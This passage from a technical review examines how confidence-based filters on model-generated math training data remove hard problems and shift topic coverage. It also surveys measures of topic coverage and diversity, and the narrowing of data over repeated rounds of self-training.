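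Part of the reason may be that the prompt suggested first trying to solve the problem and then judging whether it was solvable. A model that tries and fails may well judge the problem unsolvable. Its verdict then reflects its own ability, and the filter removes hard problems for much the same reason as the other filters do. A prompt that asked only about missing or contradictory conditions might do better.

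The average level follows from the table. Before filtering it is

$$\frac{1(43)+2(90)+3(105)+4(128)+5(134)}{500} = \frac{1720}{500} = 3.44,$$

and afterwards it is

$$\frac{1(37)+2(75)+3(81)+4(88)+5(68)}{349} = \frac{1122}{349} \approx 3.21.$$

The drop is 0.23, a little over a quarter of the drop under Shi and colleagues' agreement filter.

Filtering by the same kind of verdict kept only 47% of the 150,000 synthetic problems, compared with 70% of MATH500. Some of the extra rejections were presumably correct, but others may have been sound problems that the rewriting had made too hard for the judge.

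### Token probabilities

The mildest loss comes from *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a filter based on token probabilities. The study was designed to evaluate models by the quality of their most confident reasoning, but its selection step is the same as in a training filter. Nine open models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, each made 16 attempts at every problem. The researchers scored each attempt by the average probability of its least likely tokens (roughly the bottom tenth), pooled each model's attempts on a benchmark, and kept the top-scoring 10%.

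They worried that this would leave mostly easy problems, so they checked the levels on MATH500:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 8.6% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Most confident 10% | 10.3% | 18.6% | 22.0% | 27.8% | 21.2% |

Only level 5's share fell after filtering. Based on these shares, the filter kept about 12% of attempts at level 1, between 10% and 11% at levels 2 to 4, and 8% at level 5. The average difficulty level fell from 3.44 to 3.31.

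One likely reason for the small effect is that token probabilities depend on wording, and some models get high confidence scores by accident. Pathak and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning sometimes gave a short correct solution and then repeated a phrase such as "I'll produce answer" for thousands of characters. Repeated tokens are easy to predict, so these attempts ranked among the model's most confident.

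The filter also removed errors less reliably. For Llama 3.1 8B, keeping only the most confident tenth of attempts instead of the most confident half raised accuracy from 57% to 65%, averaged over six benchmarks. The same change lowered accuracy from 57% to 50% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 25% to 15% for Gemma 7B. A score that is only loosely related to correctness tends to keep hard problems, but it also removes few errors.

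Pathak and colleagues offer further evidence that their filter doesn't favour easy problems. Across all six benchmarks, 22.3% of the selected attempts were at problems the model solved at most four times out of 16, and 16.4% were at problems it solved every time. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how common each group was before selection. If rarely solved problems had made up 40% of all attempts, for example, a drop to 22.3% would be a large loss. The comparison by level is better evidence because it includes the starting shares.

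### Comparing the filters

| Filter | Scoring model | Average level before | Average level after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Shi and colleagues) | Weak chat model, 7 or 8 billion parameters | 3.48 | 2.66 | −0.82 |
| Solvability verdict (Seegmiller and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 3.44 | 3.21 | −0.23 |
| Token probability (Pathak and colleagues) | Nine models, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | 3.44 | 3.31 | −0.13 |

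These results don't support a fair comparison of the two methods, because the models, problems and strictness all differed. The agreement filter relied on models that solved at most 24% of MATH500, and the solvability filter on one that solves 84% of MATH. The figure of 2.66 comes from the upper end of a range of agreement thresholds, whereas the solvability verdict has no threshold. With a strong labeller and a lenient threshold, agreement filtering could easily remove less of the difficult material than the solvability filter did.

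The amount of data a filter removes also limits how far it can move the average difficulty. The solvability verdict dropped 30% of MATH500. Dropping the hardest 30% would have lowered the average to 2.81, and the actual fall was about 36% of that maximum fall. The token filter dropped 90% of attempts. Keeping only the easiest 10% would have lowered the average to about 1.1, and the actual fall was about 6% of that maximum fall. By this measure, the token filter selected attempts almost independently of human difficulty ratings, unlike the solvability verdict.

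### Whether the loss depends on who rates the difficulty

All of these comparisons use human ratings of difficulty to avoid a circular result. Many researchers instead measure difficulty by how a model performs. Tong and colleagues, for instance, use the share of a model's attempts that fail. But if difficulty means low agreement among a model's attempts, a filter that removes low-agreement problems removes difficult problems by definition. For example, if the fifth of problems with the lowest agreement were labeled "hard" and the filter's threshold were set above that fifth, finding that the filter removed every hard problem would be true but uninformative.

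Using a different model to rate the problems makes the argument less circular, but not fully independent, because the same problems tend to be hard for different models. People assigned the MATH levels without reference to any language model's attempts, so the way difficulty was measured did not guarantee the fall from 3.48 to 2.66.

Human ratings raise a different question, which is whether they capture what is difficult for a model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that they mostly don't. They collected the results of thousands of language models on public benchmarks and estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare questions and students. In the version they chose, each model has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $\beta$, and

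$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. Fitting all the results together gives each question a difficulty that doesn't depend on one model's quirks. A random quarter of the models gave almost the same ranking as all of them.

Kordi and colleagues then used Spearman correlation to compare this ranking with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings, question length and the number of steps in a solution. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Most of the correlations were below 0.3 in absolute value. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. One of the hardest questions for the models was a third-grade science question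 about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong.

This evidence bears only indirectly on the filtering results, because Kordi and colleagues never tested the 1-to-5 ratings on which the filtering measurements depend. Their MATH problems were all from level 5, the only level used by the public leaderboard that supplied the data. Restricting a sample to the hardest problems tends to weaken correlations, because difficulty varies less within it. Length and step counts are also crude proxies for human judgements of difficulty.

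Studies that cover a full range of difficulty ratings find a closer relationship between those ratings and model performance. *RIDE* (2025) used ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a competition-mathematics community, and found a correlation of 0.34 with models' error rates on individual problems. In *INTEGRALBENCH* (2025), a test of definite integrals, people rated each problem from 1 to 5. Every model was nearly perfect at levels 1 and 2, and accuracy often approached zero at the top levels. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) found that models averaged 93 to 97 on the two- and three-point questions in South Korea's university entrance exam, and 71 on the four-point questions. Some of that gap is due to format, since most of the hardest questions were not multiple-choice.

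There is also some evidence that models' internal representations of a problem's text reflect how difficult people find it. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear predictors on models' internal activations. The best predictor's output had a 0.88 correlation with human-based difficulty on AMC competition problems, while the best correlation with model-derived difficulty on GSM8K was 0.58. The two scores come from different datasets, and model-derived ratings are noisy, so the gap may have little to do with whether the ratings came from people or models.

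Filtering can greatly change the composition of a training set even when difficulty is only weakly correlated with rejection for individual problems. In the solvability table, the model rejected 49% of level 5 problems and 14% of level 1 problems, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Yet the correlation between a problem's level and its rejection is only about 0.27, because every level contains both accepted and rejected problems.

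If human ratings are a noisy guide to what models find hard, the human-rated losses probably understate how far a filter shifts the data towards problems that are easy for the model. Suppose that the filter responds only to model difficulty, and that human ratings follow model difficulty in a straight line with correlation $\rho$. Measuring both shifts in standard deviations,

$$\text{shift in human difficulty} = \rho \times \text{shift in model difficulty}.$$

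The levels in MATH500 have a standard deviation of about 1.29, so a fall of 0.82 levels is a shift of 0.64 standard deviations. With a $\rho$ of 0.5, the shift in model difficulty would be about 1.3 standard deviations. If difficulty follows a bell curve, the average surviving problem would then be easier for the model than roughly 90% of the original pool. This estimate is very uncertain because the value of $\rho$ for Shi and colleagues' weak models is unknown, but any positive correlation below 1 would make the shift in model difficulty larger than 0.64 standard deviations.

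Counts by human difficulty level also miss some losses of hard material. When filtering removes a level 1 problem that confuses the model, a table of levels counts it as easy material. Some of the level 5 problems that remain were never hard for the model. An audit that reported retention both by human level and by the error rate of unrelated models would catch both cases.

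## How topic coverage is measured and how filtering changes it

A filter that removes hard problems usually also changes the mix of subjects, because some subjects are harder for a model than others. When Shi and colleagues raised the agreement threshold on their MATH problems, counting and probability fell from 10.79% of the data to 4.31%. This change can look severe or minor depending on how coverage is measured.

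The paper gives exact shares only for counting and probability. It also charts number theory and precalculus as representative examples, and reports that, overall, several minor categories shrink noticeably as the threshold rises. Because shares add up to 100%, the other topics together must have gained the 6.48 points that counting and probability lost.

### One topic at a time

Write $p_c$ for topic $c$'s share of the problems before filtering and $q_c$ for its share afterwards. Let $r_c$ be the topic's retention rate and $r$ the retention rate of the whole pool. Then

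$$R_c = \frac{q_c}{p_c} = \frac{r_c}{r}.$$

The relative retention rate, $R_c$, is 1 when the filter keeps a topic's problems at the same rate as problems overall. For counting and probability it is 4.31/10.79, or 0.40, so if the filter kept 30% of all problems, it kept about 12% of these. A counting and probability problem was 0.37 times as likely to be kept as a problem on another topic.

This measure is the easiest to interpret and needs only the two shares. But it doesn't show the overall loss, since a filter that discards 90% of every topic gives each of them an $R_c$ of 1. It also doesn't account for how large a topic is. A topic that falls from 0.5% of the data to 0.2% has the same relative retention rate as counting and probability, though the rest of the training set barely changes.

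### The whole mix

Total variation distance adds up the changes in share and halves the result:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|.$$

Total variation is the fraction of the filtered set that someone would have to swap for problems on other topics to restore the original mix. With every topic except counting and probability pooled into one group, it is 0.065, or 65 problems in every 1,000. It gives little weight to rare topics, because a topic with 2% of the data can lose at most two percentage points.

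The Kullback-Leibler divergence works with ratios instead of differences:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c} = \sum_c q_c \ln R_c.$$

This is the average logarithm of the relative retention rate, taken over the problems that remain. For the two groups it is

$$0.0431\ln(0.40) + 0.9569\ln(1.073) \approx 0.028 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. The order of the two sets matters. Measured the other way round, as $D(p\,\|\,q)$, the divergence is 0.036 nats, and it becomes infinite if any topic disappears.

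The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing both sets with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m).$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. However, its values are often tiny and can't easily be translated into a number of problems.

The effective number of topics is the exponential of the entropy:

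$$N(p) = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Big).$$

$N$ is 7 for seven equally large topics and close to 1 when one topic has nearly all the examples. It measures evenness regardless of which topics are present, so it would stay the same if algebra and geometry exchanged shares. Filtering can raise $N$ if it mainly removes examples from the largest topic.

It helps to compare the observed values with those for a filter that removed counting and probability completely:

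| Measure | Observed fall to 4.31% | Complete disappearance |
|---|---|---|
| Relative retention rate | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.065 | 0.108 |
| Divergence of filtered from original | 0.028 | 0.114 |
| Divergence of original from filtered | 0.036 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Effective number of topics (6.96 before) | 6.63 | 6.00 |

The last row assumes that the other six topics are equally large before and after filtering. Even losing the whole topic would lower the effective number of topics by only about one, so a severe loss in one topic can change that number only slightly.

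The total variation and the divergences in the middle column are minimum values, because pooling topics can lower them but never raise them. If number theory and precalculus had each lost two points as well, total variation would be 0.105. A finer list of topics gives an equal or larger distance, so two studies' figures are comparable only if they used the same categories.

A lenient filter also has little room to change the mix. Since the original set consists of the kept problems and the discarded ones,

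$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{original}, \text{kept}) = (1-r)\,\mathrm{TV}(\text{discarded}, \text{kept}).$$

A filter that keeps 95% of the problems can't produce a total variation distance above 0.05, even if everything it discards comes from one subject. A low distance can therefore mean either that the filter removed a similar share of each subject or that it removed very little.

### Testing a shift against chance

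A filter that ignored topics altogether would still change the shares slightly, just as a random hand of cards rarely has equal numbers of each suit. If such a filter keeps $n$ problems out of $N$, the standard error of a topic's share afterwards is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

Shi and colleagues report shares rather than counts, so the number of problems that survived filtering is uncertain, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If 1,000 of the 6,000 problems survived, the standard error is 0.9 points, and the fall of 6.48 points is about seven times as large. If only 200 survived, the fall is still three standard errors. They may have singled out counting and probability because its share changed a lot, so a strict test should allow for having seven topics to choose from, but three standard errors is enough even then.

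To test all the topics together, a convenient statistic is

$$G = 2n\,D(q\,\|\,p),$$

which under a topic-blind filter roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of topics. For the two groups, chance alone gives a $G$ above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The observed divergence gives about 55 with 1,000 survivors and 11 with 200.

Small samples inflate these distances because random changes in topic share add up instead of canceling out. With seven equally large topics and a pool much larger than the kept set, a filter that ignores topic produces an average total variation of about 0.07 when it keeps 200 problems and about 0.02 when it keeps 2,000. A seven-topic distance of 0.07 reported without the number of problems kept is therefore very weak evidence that filtering favored some topics over others.

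A permutation test can check, for any distance measure, whether the shift in topic coverage is larger than chance would usually produce. The researcher keeps the list of problems fixed, shuffles the "kept" and "discarded" labels among them, recomputes the distance, and repeats this several thousand times. The shift is convincing if the real distance exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones.

None of these tests accounts for the randomness of the model's attempts. With ten new attempts at each problem, some borderline problems would move above the threshold and others below it. Rerunning the whole filter with new attempts is the simplest way to measure how much the topic shares change.

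### Measures without fixed topics

Machine-written problems often come without subject labels. Researchers can still compare them with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

One approach is to cluster the embeddings and treat each cluster as a topic. All the measures above also work on clusters. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) used the entropy of the cluster assignments to choose varied values, such as city names, for synthetic training examples. The results depend on how many clusters the researcher chooses and on which texts the embedding model places close together. A probability question about marbles may end up in the same cluster as a division question about marbles because they share a setting.

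The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, dispenses with clusters. It starts from a matrix $K$ of similarities between every pair of the $n$ problems, with each problem's similarity to itself set to 1. If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score measures the effective number of distinct problems in a set. A set of two identical problems scores 1, a set of two completely dissimilar problems scores 2, and a set of two problems with a similarity of 0.5 scores about 1.75. If problems on the same topic all had similarity 1 and problems on different topics had similarity 0, the score would equal the effective number of topics.

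Like the previous measure, this score measures how varied a set is, not which topics it covers. A filter could replace counting problems with equally varied algebra problems and leave the score unchanged. The score also can't exceed the number of problems, so a filtered set may score lower just because it is smaller. A fair comparison is between the filtered set and random subsets of the original data of the same size.

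A diversity score for a whole set can also be used to score each item in it. Greenstein and colleagues define an item's contribution as the set's diversity with the item minus its diversity without it, and they use this to decide which generated examples to keep. The same calculation could rank the problems that a filter discards by how much variety each would restore. Scoring each new item takes time at least proportional to the number of items already in the set. This was manageable for their roughly 2,000 examples, and they suggest comparing against a subsample for much larger sets.

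The average distance between pairs of embeddings takes less compute to measure, but it can miss large differences between datasets. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared answers written by people with answers written by language models. The average distance was 0.971 for the human answers and 0.951 for the synthetic ones. The gap was clearer on a measure of how little the answers' wording overlapped, where the human answers scored 89.2 out of 100 and the synthetic ones 79.6. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that different models' answers to the same general questions tend to have similar content, so the small gap in average distance may accurately reflect a small difference in meaning.

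But even with perfect embeddings, the average distance would barely change when a topic shrinks. Suppose again that problems on the same topic are identical and problems on different topics are completely dissimilar, with the other six topics equal in size. Cutting counting and probability from 10.79% to 4.31% would lower the average distance only from 0.856 to 0.846, so someone looking only at that number would probably conclude that filtering had done no harm.

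### Separating topic from difficulty

A shift in topics may be nothing more than a shift in difficulty. Imagine two topics with equal numbers of problems. In one, 80% of the problems are easy, and in the other, 40% are. The filter ignores topic and keeps 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones. The retention rates are then

$$0.8(0.9) + 0.2(0.3) = 0.78 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4(0.9) + 0.6(0.3) = 0.54.$$

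The topic mix moves from 50/50 to 59/41, although problems of the same difficulty have the same chance of surviving in either topic. An ordinary permutation test would correctly detect a significant shift in topics, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

Standardising by difficulty level separates the two. Let $r_{c\ell}$ be the retention rate of topic $c$'s problems at level $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ the share of the whole pool at that level. The standardised retention rate,

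$$r_c^{\text{std}} = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, r_{c\ell},$$

is the rate the topic would have had with the same mix of levels as the whole pool. In the example, both topics have a standardised rate of 0.66, so the topic effect vanishes.

Some combinations of topic and level may contain too few problems for this. An alternative is to use only the pool's overall retention rate at each level, $r_\ell$, and calculate how many of a topic's problems should survive if topic made no difference. With $n_{c\ell}$ for the number of problems on topic $c$ at level $\ell$,

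$$\text{expected}_c = \sum_\ell n_{c\ell}\, r_\ell .$$

The ratio of actual to expected survivors is 1 if the topic's mix of difficulty levels explains its losses, and less than 1 if the topic lost more than the mix predicts.

The retention rates of the solvability filter that Seegmiller and colleagues tested on MATH500 fall from 86% at level 1 to 51% at level 5. These rates can be applied to two invented topics. The easy topic has 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10% of its problems at levels 1 to 5, and the hard one has 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%. Based on level mix alone, the filter would be expected to keep 78% of the easy topic and 65% of the hard one. If it kept only 52% of the hard topic, the ratio of actual to expected retention would be 0.80. The hard topic's level mix would explain the drop from 78% to 65%, and something specific to the topic would explain the further drop to 52%.

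No study of a confidence-based filter appears to include such a calculation. Shi and colleagues report the shift in levels and the shift in topics separately, while Seegmiller and colleagues break their results down by level alone. Shi and colleagues' pool is large enough for the calculation, since seven topics and five levels make 35 groups, with about 170 problems in each on average. MATH500 has only about 14 per group, so a 70% retention rate in one group would have a standard error of 12 percentage points.

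The published figures allow a rough check even without those 35 rates. If retention in Shi and colleagues' data fell by a constant factor of about 0.64 per level, as estimated earlier, the filter kept level 5 problems at about 0.41 times the overall rate. It kept counting and probability problems at 0.40 times the overall rate, so rated difficulty alone could explain the loss only if nearly all of them were at level 5. Each MATH subject contains a range of levels, so something other than the rated level probably contributed.

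This check assumes that the same threshold produced the shifts in difficulty and topic coverage, and that the filter removes steadily more problems at each higher difficulty level. If it removed nearly all level 5 problems and few others, difficulty could explain more of the shift in topic coverage.

The extra loss may still come from difficulty that the ratings don't capture. Because the MATH levels are set within each subject, counting problems may be harder for a model than their levels suggest. Mistakes in counting problems, such as counting some arrangements twice or overlooking a case, may also lead to many different answers, which would lower agreement. Standardising by the error rates of unrelated models would remove more of the hidden difficulty than standardising by human levels.

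Standardising by the labelling model's own agreement would be as circular as using it to define difficulty, and the topic effect would disappear by definition. The filter could then appear neutral between topics even if it had removed most of one.

A dataset deliberately filtered for difficulty gives separate evidence that topic and difficulty are related. For reinforcement learning experiments, Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, took DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 problems with difficulty scores from 0 to 10, and kept the 5,399 problems (about 5%) that scored at least 8.5. The resulting set, which they call DeepMath-Hard, has a larger share of differential geometry, topology and abstract algebra than the full collection, and a smaller share of standard calculus.

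An agreement filter selects in the opposite direction, so on the same collection it would presumably favour calculus and remove much of the abstract mathematics. This evidence is indirect, because Kazakov and Javat selected by difficulty score, not agreement. Part of the link between difficulty and topic may also come from the scoring. If a rater counts advanced subject matter as difficulty, even a simple topology exercise gets a high score.

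Kazakov and Javat controlled both topic and difficulty in another of their training sets, drawn from Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. They sampled 10,000 puzzles by combinations of task and difficulty, matching the mix of tasks to the original training data and the mix of easy, medium and hard puzzles to the official test set. This doesn't measure a filter's effect, but a researcher could use similar sampling to build a comparison set for a filter. The problems would be drawn at random to match the filtered set's mix of difficulty levels, but not its topics. Any difference in topics between the two sets would then be an effect that rated difficulty doesn't explain.

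### Whether small topics lose the most

Shi and colleagues observe that minor categories shrink more, and describe the discarded problems as often harder or on less common topics. An agreement filter scores each problem separately, regardless of how many others are on the same topic, so it doesn't remove topics because they are small. A topic's share of the data grows if the model is consistent on it and shrinks if the model is inconsistent, whatever the topic's size.

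Small topics could still tend to have low agreement. If a topic is rare in the pool because it is rare in mathematical writing generally, the model has probably seen less of it in training and may be less consistent on it. This effect depends on how rare the topic was in the model's earlier training data, which may differ greatly from how rare it is in the pool. Counting and probability also isn't especially rare in the pool. It started at 10.79%, compared with 14.3% if all seven topics had equal shares.

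Chance also makes small topics look more vulnerable. At a true retention rate of 30%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points for a topic with 50 problems and 1.2 points for one with 1,500. The topics with the largest losses will therefore tend to be small, as will those with the largest gains. Small topics really are more likely to disappear altogether. At the same 30% rate, a topic with five problems has a 17% chance of losing all of them, while the chance is negligible for a topic with 50.

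Image classification offers a cleaner test because researchers have run confidence filters on datasets whose classes are the same size. In FixMatch (2020), a model learns from a few labelled images and then labels the rest itself. It trains on one of these "pseudo-labels" only if it gives that label a probability above a threshold, typically 95%, that is the same for every class. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) examined FixMatch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equal classes. The pseudo-labels were highly unbalanced, especially early in training, even though both the labelled and the unlabelled images were balanced.

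Class size can't explain that imbalance. Wang and colleagues attribute it largely to similarity between classes. For example, FixMatch often labelled ships as planes. They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the classes that CLIP predicted least often were usually ones that closely resembled others. Raising the confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse. It is also more severe when the classes differ in size, and the model then mistakes rare classes for common ones.

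Image classes are only partly comparable to mathematics topics. In image classification the class is the label, so a ship confidently mislabelled as a plane moves into the plane class. A counting problem with a wrong answer is still a counting problem. Removing examples can therefore change the mix in both kinds of dataset, but wrong labels change it only for images.

A fixed threshold also delays learning of the harder classes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *FlexMatch* that after 200,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, FixMatch, which uses a fixed threshold, had learned half of the classes poorly and was 56% accurate overall. Their method, FlexMatch, which lowers the threshold for classes with few confident predictions, had reached 94% by then. Most of that gap closed with more training. With 40 labelled images, the best accuracy was 92.5% for FixMatch and 95.0% for FlexMatch.

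FlexMatch did worse than FixMatch on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers in which some digits are much more common than others. With 40 labelled images, its error rate was 8.2%, against 3.8% for FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues think FlexMatch treated small classes as difficult ones. A rare digit produces few confident predictions because there are few pictures of it. Its threshold therefore stayed low and let in wrong labels even after the model had learned the digit well. FixMatch, which uses a single high threshold, had little trouble with this easy task, so a fixed threshold need not harm a small category that the model finds easy.

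More recent results are also mixed. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FixMatch and FlexMatch on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset with 100 labelled images. FixMatch had an error rate of 53%, and FlexMatch 43%. On TissueMNIST, a set of medical images, FixMatch did slightly better, with an error rate of 55% against 58%. Jiang and colleagues also note that the images a threshold discards lie mostly near the boundaries between classes, which fits the view that the filter acts on confusion between classes and not on class size.

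### Label quality within a topic

Counting the problems left in each topic after filtering doesn't show whether their labels are right. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021), a theoretical and experimental study of training on pseudo-labels, argues that groups on which a model is already accurate receive better pseudo-labels and improve further. Groups with low initial accuracy receive worse labels, and the model's accuracy on them can fall. Filtering could therefore leave a weak topic with fewer problems and more label errors among those that remain.

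Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured how confidence filtering affects different groups of examples when models decline to answer below a confidence threshold. They define a group's coverage as the share of its examples that pass, which is equivalent to a topic's retention rate. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, they raised the threshold until the model answered half of all examples. Accuracy on the examples it answered rose from 77% to 95% in the second-weakest group, but only from 65% to 75% in the weakest. If those answers had been training labels, the error rate in the weakest group would have been five times that in the second-weakest. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the weakest group fell as the threshold rose.

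Those models were answering test questions, not labelling training data, and Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which models were known to rely on misleading cues. Topics in mathematics may differ less than the groups in those datasets. But their method of comparison is well suited to training data too. They compared each model with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers, spread at random over the groups. The real models did worse than this reference on the weakest group.

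For a training filter, the same reference measures how much of a topic shift comes from removing wrong labels. Suppose two topics have 1,000 problems each, pseudo-labels are correct on 600 problems in the first and 300 in the second, and the filter keeps 600 correct labels and 100 wrong ones. Randomly drawing 600 of the correct labels and 100 of the wrong ones would give about 436 problems on the first topic and 264 on the second, a 62/38 mix. If the real filter leaves a 75/25 mix, the move from 50/50 to 62/38 reflects the difference in label accuracy. The other 13 points arise because the filter keeps problems from the first topic at a higher rate, even after accounting for label correctness. The calculation needs reference answers, which MATH provides.

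## What happens when filtering is repeated over several rounds

Developers often fine-tune a model on its filtered answers, have the new model attempt the problems again, and filter those attempts to make the next training set. Over several rounds, the range of problems with answers that pass the filter can grow or shrink, depending largely on whether the model improves on problems it hasn't trained on.

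### How one round shapes the next

When an agreement filter is applied repeatedly to a fixed pool of problems, fine-tuning on the problems that pass the first round makes their answers more probable, so they pass more easily in the second. Agreement on the rejected problems can change only as a side effect of this training. If it falls, fewer of them pass in the next round, and the training set shifts further towards easy material. Researchers use the term "tail narrowing" for this gradual loss of rare and difficult items from the tails of the data.

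As a model improves, the filter can also admit problems it used to reject. A model that has become better at algebra may now give the same answer every time to a problem that used to produce five different answers, and that problem then enters the training set for the first time.

The threshold amplifies changes in the leading answer's share of attempts on harder problems, whether training raises or lowers it. In the earlier pool of 1,000 problems, that share was 0.9 for easy problems, 0.5 for medium ones and 0.3 for hard ones, and a 70% threshold kept about 494, 52 and 2 of them. If training raises the shares to 0.95, 0.6 and 0.4, the filter keeps about 500, 115 and 11, and hard problems go from 0.4% of the training set to 1.8%. If the easy share rises to 0.95 but the medium and hard shares fall to 0.4 and 0.2, the filter keeps about 500 easy problems, 16 medium ones and usually no hard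 ones.

In general, hard problems make up a larger share of the retained data only if their retention rate grows by a larger factor than the rate for the whole pool. A correctness filter makes this easier because each problem contributes solutions in proportion to the model's success rate, which can't exceed 1, so easy problems have little room to grow. If success rises from 0.8 to 0.9 on an easy problem and from 0.05 to 0.10 on a hard one, the ratio of easy to hard solutions falls from 16:1 to 9:1.

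A problem that fails the filter in one round can return in the next if each round starts again from the full pool, but if each round filters only the survivors of the last one, the problem stays out however much the model improves. In that case, a medium-difficulty problem with a 17% chance of passing each round would have a 0.5% chance of lasting three rounds.

### Four rounds on mathematics problems

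*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) is an early, close study of this loop. It used four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and problems from GSM8K, MATH and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. In the first of four rounds, the researchers trained each model on the datasets' own worked solutions. In each later round, the latest model attempted every problem $k$ times, and the researchers trained on the attempts that reached the reference answer.

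This is a correctness filter, so no wrong final answers entered the data. The researchers restarted from the untrained base model in every round, so earlier rounds could affect later ones only through the data.

With one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models ended up worse on GSM8K than after the first round. With more attempts, accuracy rose but stopped improving after the third round. The main experiment used eight attempts:

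| Model | Training problems solved at least once | GSM8K, first round | GSM8K, after self-training | MATH, first round | MATH, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6% | 31.3% | 33.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9% | 45.0% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.6% | 57.5% | 59.1% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 79.8% | 60.7% | 68.9% | 28.7% | 31.1% |

Llama 3 improved on the easier test and got worse on the harder one, as tail narrowing would predict. Each of the other three models either improved on both tests or got worse on both. DeepSeek-Math solved the most training problems and improved the most, but Mistral got worse even though it solved more than Llama 2 did. The share of training problems a model solves therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

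Ding and colleagues also found that the self-generated data had a smaller share of difficult problems, shorter solutions and lower perplexity than the original MATH data. Perplexity is the exponential of the surprisal defined earlier, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Low perplexity is weak evidence about the filter, because even unfiltered model-written text tends to be more predictable to a similar model than human text is. The comparisons show a bias towards easy and predictable material, but they don't show whether it grows, because they don't compare one round with the next.

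To illustrate how such a bias could compound, Ding and colleagues describe a bell curve whose variance is multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 when sampling favours likely items. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 in every round, the standard deviation after four rounds is 64% of its original value. The share of items more than two original standard deviations from the mean then falls from 4.6% to about 0.2%, although the middle of the curve looks much the same. This illustration leaves out the opposing effect of the model getting better at items in the tails.

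The researchers also tested whether the missing problems caused the plateau. Whenever all $k$ attempts at a problem failed, they added the dataset's reference solution, so every problem had at least one correct solution in the training set. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary self-training across the models and numbers of attempts they tried. Adding these solutions reduced the damage from using only one or two attempts, and with more attempts it eased the plateau somewhat.

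That result supports the view that losing hard problems holds the model back, but it has at least two other possible explanations. The additions made the training set larger, and they brought in human-written reasoning. A comparison that added the same number of reference solutions for problems the model had already solved would have helped separate these effects. Ding and colleagues then developed a method that gives the model hints on the problems it fails.

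### The same loop with images

In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. (The Matthew effect is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the rich getting richer.) They ran five rounds on about 8,000 mathematics problems with images, again filtering for correctness and restarting from the base model each round.

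The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five difficulty levels. In the data Qwen2-VL-7B generated with 16 attempts per problem, 51.1% of the correct solutions were to level 1 problems and 1.5% were to level 5 problems. If both levels had the same number of problems, the average level 1 problem yielded about 34 times as many correct solutions as the average level 5 problem.

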